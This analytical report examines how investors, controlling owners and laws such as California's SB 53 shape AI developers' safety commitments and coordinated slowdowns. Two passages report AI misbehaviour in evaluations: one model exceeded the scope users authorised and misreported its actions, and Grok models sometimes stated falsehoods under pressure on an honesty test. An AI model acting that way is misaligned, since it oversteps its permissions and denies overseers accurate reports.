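Government pressure can also turn into investor pressure. The investors who sought a settlement had not publicly objected to Anthropic's limits before the Pentagon made them costly. They did not get their way, but this was a fairly mild test, because the contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's revenue and the company had a good chance of limiting the wider damage in court.

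### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision. Under its framework, the choice belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated, and no public account mentions the nonprofit's safety committee stepping in. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit, but objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

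No investor is known to have opposed the cancellation, although OpenAI was trying to raise billions of dollars at the time and a new flagship model would presumably have helped. The investors either accepted the decision or complained privately without success.

Commercial interests could also explain the cancellation. Businesses give OpenAI's models access to their files and systems, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product for them. An investor who cared only about profit might have cancelled it as well. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A better test of investors' patience would be a model that worked well and that customers badly wanted, but that OpenAI withheld for a year because of a danger to people who were not its customers.

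### Anthropic's delay after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, Frazier and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita had discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicted with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Eleven days after the listing, the company made its first big decision on the subject when it postponed its next model's *pretraining* (the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data) from November to January.

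*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei said no specific incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) added that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the models already on sale were unaffected.

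The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that Monday and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)). The day's gain added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value. By Thursday the shares had reached a record $123.18 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

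It would be a mistake to conclude that investors liked the delay, because several other things could have moved the price:

- The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), linked the rise to rumours of strong November sales. An analyst expected annualised recurring revenue to have grown about 10% in the month, from $81 billion.
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.
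- The shares were already recovering. They had gained almost 11% on the Friday, after falling that week to $73.85, well below the offer price of $83 (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)).

The shares might have risen further without the delay, so their rise shows only that other good news outweighed any harm investors expected from the delay.

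They may also have expected little commercial harm from the delay. A model that starts training in January would not have earned money in December anyway, and customers could keep buying the existing ones. Lifland (2026) considered the essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is about right, Anthropic probably gave up very little of its commercial lead.

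No shareholder vote or lawsuit against the delay had become public by 5 December. A vote would have been pointless because the founders control just over half of the general votes. A lawsuit would be difficult too. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, so a shareholder might complain that the company had misdescribed its plans. But someone who bought at $83 has no loss to claim while the shares trade above that price. The September lawsuit reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* came from chatbot subscribers, not shareholders, and accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down together.

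Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's priorities can still sell. The shares fell in their first days of trading, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested the governance terms in the prospectus as one possible reason. A low price matters to Anthropic because it pays its staff partly in shares and may want to sell more of them. If a future delay lowered the share price by 30%, managers would face pressure from their own employees as well as from the market.

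Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the record was more mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and at other times circumstances that outsiders cannot easily see force its decisions.

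### Looser safety frameworks

Developers can also avoid a conflict over a particular model by relaxing their rules in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this to some extent in 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework introduced the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release. It also removed persuasion, such as a model's ability to change people's political views, from the dangers OpenAI formally tested for. OpenAI said it would address that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

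In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard that its next model would probably have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against some of the most capable insiders, such as employees with broad access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing suggests that the launch date influenced the change, although the company may simply have reviewed the standard closely for the first time because it was about to apply it.

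Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements without help from governments. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims.

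No public document shows an investor asking for any of these changes. Timing is weak evidence of investor pressure, as the February 2026 revision shows. Anthropic published it on 24 February, less than two weeks after closing a $30 billion funding round. Hegseth met Amodei the same day and pressed him to accept the Pentagon's terms. Competitors were also releasing stronger models every few weeks. The timing is consistent with pressure from investors, the government or competitors, but Anthropic's stated reasons support only competition as the explanation.

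The reasons a company gives are not conclusive either. A company that believes its competitors are less careful may say "Our competitors would overtake us" out of concern for safety, but an investor worried about market share would say the same thing. Since both motives lead to the same wording and the same policy, readers cannot tell from the text of a framework which one mattered more.

The changes did not all go in the same direction. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but in November it delayed a model anyway. Managers may want the freedom to choose when to stop. Investors have reason to like this too, because they can challenge a manager's judgement more easily than a fixed rule.

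### What the public record can miss

A successful override would leave little in writing, and outsiders would see only a model going on sale on the planned date. The public hears about a safety decision mainly when the developer sticks to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only if overrides usually become public, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they do. Suppose investors had secretly overturned five safety decisions. If each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be about 3%.

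Managers can also act on what they expect investors to want. A chief executive who expects to raise $20 billion in March may, without discussing it with anyone, schedule a safety test so that it cannot delay the February launch. Because no investor made a request, even someone with complete access to the company's messages might find no evidence of influence. Amodei's leaked 2025 memo about Gulf money is unusual because it acknowledged this kind of soft power before the company had accepted the investment.

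Competition makes it even harder to attribute a rushed launch to investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Even a developer with no outside investors would lose customers if it held back a good model while its competitors released theirs. Showing that an investor was responsible would require evidence that the company would have waited without the investor's involvement.

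Some records would come close to providing that evidence. The most useful would show that a developer decided to withhold a model, had contact with an investor, and then reversed the decision without new test results. A contract that made funding depend on a launch date would also be strong evidence. Minutes of OpenAI's safety committee might record such a reversal, and investors' side letters might contain such a funding condition, but both are confidential.

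Most of what is known about earlier years came from former employees, regulators and lawsuits, often long afterwards. Microsoft acknowledged the Indian test about a year and a half after it happened, and texts its executives sent about OpenAI's new directors came out in court more than two years later. Evidence about how investors behaved in 2026 may not appear until 2028 or later.

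## What happens to safety commitments when one owner has outright control?

A safety commitment lasts only as long as the controlling owner supports it, unless a law or contract makes it binding. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, one owner, or two acting together, can choose the directors, and through them the people who write and apply the safety framework. Control also lets an owner resist pressure to release a model. A founder with most of the votes can withhold one for a year even if every other shareholder objects.

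| Developer | Votes | Share of the equity | Who can change the safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes | Page and Brin: roughly 6% | Google's managers, subject to Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: 60.8% | About 13.5% | Zuckerberg as chief executive, subject to a board he can replace |
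| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Elon Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes | About 42% before the listing | Musk as chief executive, subject to a board he can replace |

### How secure the founders are

The figure for Zuckerberg's share of the votes comes from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and is as of 1 April. He owns almost all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. He could sell almost a third of his holding, keep about 9% of the company, and still cast half the votes, assuming the shares he sold became Class A.

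Outside shareholders put ten proposals to Meta's annual meeting in May 2026. One asked for a report on the company's use of data in AI, and another concerned its two classes of shares. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reports that all ten failed and that holders of more than 92% of the votes took part. At that turnout, a proposal that everyone except Zuckerberg supported would have received only about 34% of the votes cast.

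Zuckerberg has used this security to keep spending on projects investors disliked. In 2022 the fund Altimeter Capital publicly urged Meta to cap its spending on virtual reality at $5 billion a year. Meta cut thousands of jobs that winter, but its virtual reality division still accounted for 18% of its costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. An owner who can overrule investors on spending could also hold back a model against their wishes. Zuckerberg has not publicly done this, so his spending is evidence that he could but doesn't show whether he would.

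Musk is even more secure. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board. Musk would therefore still choose that majority if his share of all the votes fell below half, provided he held most of the Class B votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter from pension fund overseers who objected that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose these posts only by voting against himself.

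Page and Brin are in a weaker position because neither has a majority alone, and no known agreement requires them to vote together. Neither runs Alphabet day to day, and in practice its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule DeepMind without asking either.

### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. According to later press accounts, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google agreed but never named the board's members.

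The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. According to press reports in May 2021, they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

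DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares, so it could replace the laboratory's directors, and it also covered its losses. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders' best leverage was probably that they and their researchers could leave, but they did not publicly threaten to. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, which made a separation even less likely.

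The promise on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had wanted the original ban, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. He argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may well have changed his mind, but even if he had not, nobody outside Google could have held the company to the old promise.

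Google DeepMind's current promises are in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024. Internal councils decide whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are adequate, and all of them answer to Google's management. In March 2025 the company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public several weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking an international commitment. Google said it was meeting its public commitments, and the company faced no penalty.

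### xAI's record

xAI was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. It produced a draft on time, but the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months and missed that deadline as well. The framework came out on 20 August 2025, six weeks after xAI had released Grok 4, then its most capable model. The model's safety report came out the same day.

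Some of the framework's thresholds are so easy to meet that they barely constrain xAI. For honesty, xAI uses a test called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure states something that contradicts its own beliefs. The framework allows any rate below 50%. xAI reported 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for a version of Grok 4.1 released that November, so the newer model did worse but still passed.

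In the winter of 2025–26 Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. This is the best-known harm from Grok, and it was outside the framework's main subjects, which are catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Four of the people depicted are suing xAI in a proposed class action in San José, and the company wants to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

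xAI also dropped a commitment in its legal form. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. It gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Journalists did not report the change until August 2025. By contrast, OpenAI could not restructure without first negotiating with two attorneys general, because a charity controlled it.

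### Do promises survive a change of owner?

The form of the deal determines which obligations survive. If a buyer acquires a developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal entity, with the same contracts and debts. In a merger, the surviving company takes over the obligations of the one that disappears. If the buyer only hires the staff and licenses the models, it takes on just the obligations it agrees to. A published safety framework is usually a policy rather than a contract or debt, so the new owner can keep, rewrite or withdraw it, subject to any law that requires one.

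SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's prospectus treats the deal as one between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both. Musk therefore remained the person who could change xAI's safety framework. The lawsuits over Grok and xAI's legal duties also continued.

The takeover may have changed the financial pressure on xAI more than it changed the company's safety promises. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the combined business had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. A delayed Grok model matters less to a company that also launches rockets and sells internet access. But SpaceX lost another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it has reasons to want more revenue from AI.

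When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, both companies had already signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023. Both signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Microsoft published a safety framework in February 2025, but Inflection, which no longer had the staff to build frontier models, does not appear to have published one. The researchers who moved were therefore still working under voluntary commitments, but their new employer did not have the legal duties that Inflection had as a public benefit corporation.

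Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and companions. It hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. Character.AI still had its users and its promises about the safety of teenagers, but it had lost the people who designed the technology.

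Two months later a Florida mother sued both companies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had contributed to the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how far responsibility extends to a company that hires a developer's team and licenses its technology without buying the business.

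| Deal | What carried over | What lapsed or stayed behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google and DeepMind (2014) | DeepMind's existing contracts and debts | The ethics board never became a public check; Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| SpaceX and xAI (2026) | Lawsuits, contracts and legal duties; the framework, as a policy | Nothing known; the benefit-corporation duty had already gone |
| Microsoft and Inflection (2024) | Nothing automatically; Microsoft's own commitments cover the staff's new work | The public benefit duty and the Seoul promise |
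| Google and Character.AI (2024) | Nothing automatically; Google's own framework covers the staff's new work | Promises to Character.AI's users |

A seller can write a safety promise into the sale contract, but someone has to be willing to enforce it. That job usually falls to the founders, who by then often work for the buyer and own shares in it.

### Laws that count the parent's revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is more durable than a sale contract because a new owner cannot cancel it. It also uses control to decide which developers face the heaviest duties.

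The act applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). They must write, implement and comply with a safety framework (Mayer Brown, 2025), and publish it. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns (California State Assembly).

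The statute defines an *affiliate* as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another (Counsel Stack reproduces the definition), but it does not define control. Federal securities rules use almost the same phrase and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, contracts or otherwise. A California court might borrow that definition, which is broader than Delaware's and has no minimum percentage.

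Suppose Fenwick, an invented developer with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Harrow, an invented supermarket chain, has $9 billion in revenue. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that the revenue that counts is company-wide and need not come from AI. Harrow's grocery sales could therefore make Fenwick a large developer if Harrow controlled it.

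| Relationship in the relevant year | Revenue counted | Is Fenwick a large frontier developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No connection | $40 million | No |
| Harrow owns all of Fenwick | $9.04 billion | Yes |
| Harrow has 60% of the votes | $9.04 billion | Yes |
| One person has a majority of the votes in both | $9.04 billion | Yes |
| Harrow has 30% of the votes and two of seven directors | Depends on whether Harrow has control | Probably not |
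| Harrow has no shares but supplies all of Fenwick's computing | $40 million | Probably not |

In the second, third and fourth rows, Fenwick must publish a framework and follow it, although its model is no more dangerous than in the first row. An independent Fenwick would still have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. But the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes civil penalties only for large developers, including for breaking their own frameworks. An investor that wanted to keep a small developer outside these rules would have a reason to avoid taking control.

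The duties apply to Fenwick, not to Harrow. If Harrow ordered Fenwick to release a model in breach of the framework, California could fine Fenwick up to $1 million per violation, and Harrow would be affected only as Fenwick's owner. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $200.97 billion, or about $1 million every two and a half minutes. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter an owner with that much revenue, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

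A controlling owner can also have the developer rewrite its framework before a launch, as long as the developer publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. California's Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions every year and may recommend updates (National Law Review), so it could propose a definition of control.

As legislators passed it in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whoever owned the developer. Under that test, Fenwick's status would have depended on its own training costs. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. New York's act is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report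 a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company that puts such a model on the EU market must assess and reduce the risks, whatever its revenue and whether or not another company owns it. Fenwick would therefore have these duties in every row of the table if it sold its model in the EU.

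Ownership matters more to the size of the penalty. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $6 billion, or about 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation. For Fenwick, the maximum would be €15 million if only its own turnover counted, but about $270 million if Harrow's did too. EU competition law normally counts the whole group's turnover when a parent has decisive influence over a subsidiary. Courts have not yet decided whether these fines should be calculated the same way.

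### Who may agree to slow down

Control also determines which developers can coordinate on safety without risking an antitrust suit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two separate parties.

In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under antitrust law, because they do not count as separate. Copperweld, a steel company, owned a pipe maker called Regal. When a former Regal executive started a competing business, Copperweld warned other companies against dealing with him, and one supplier cancelled an order. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired. The Court reversed the verdict because the two companies had the same interests and Copperweld could take full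 control of Regal whenever it wished.

Google can therefore order DeepMind to delay a model, or agree on a delay with it, without breaching section 1. SpaceX can do the same with xAI. Before 2023, Google could have told both DeepMind and Google Brain to slow down, although the two laboratories competed for researchers and prestige. But Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic does not make them one company, so section 1 would apply if they agreed to delay their next models. Lower courts have often extended the Copperweld rule to majority-owned subsidiaries, but they disagree about how much ownership is enough.

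Under this rule, developers with independent owners, which can check one another through competition and criticism, face legal risk if they agree to take precautions together. A single company that owned them all could slow the development of every model with one instruction and reverse it just as easily. A merger that created such a company would have to pass review under section 7 of the Clayton Act.

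### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California.

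The subscribers argue that these statements formed an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what they pay for. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to the four services. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California.

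They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Under their theory, Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model would be lawful if Anthropic made it alone. So would any delay that Zuckerberg or Musk ordered at his own company.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Two are particularly useful to the plaintiffs. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he saw a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work.

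The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Four executives publicly endorsing a proposal is more than parallel conduct, but nobody has reported a schedule, a limit on training or a way of checking compliance. The companies could also argue that they were mainly urging the government to act, which antitrust law generally protects. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, which makes it harder to show that subscribers got slower progress.

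If a court did find an agreement, developers might not be able to defend it by arguing that it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers' professional society had argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers would have a better case for narrower cooperation, such as sharing information about dangerous capabilities, because it need not limit what any of them sells.

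No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Congress could remove the problem with an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. President Trump has also rejected the executives' calls for regulation. Until that changes, the legally safest way for separately controlled developers to slow down is for each to act alone and bear the commercial cost itself.
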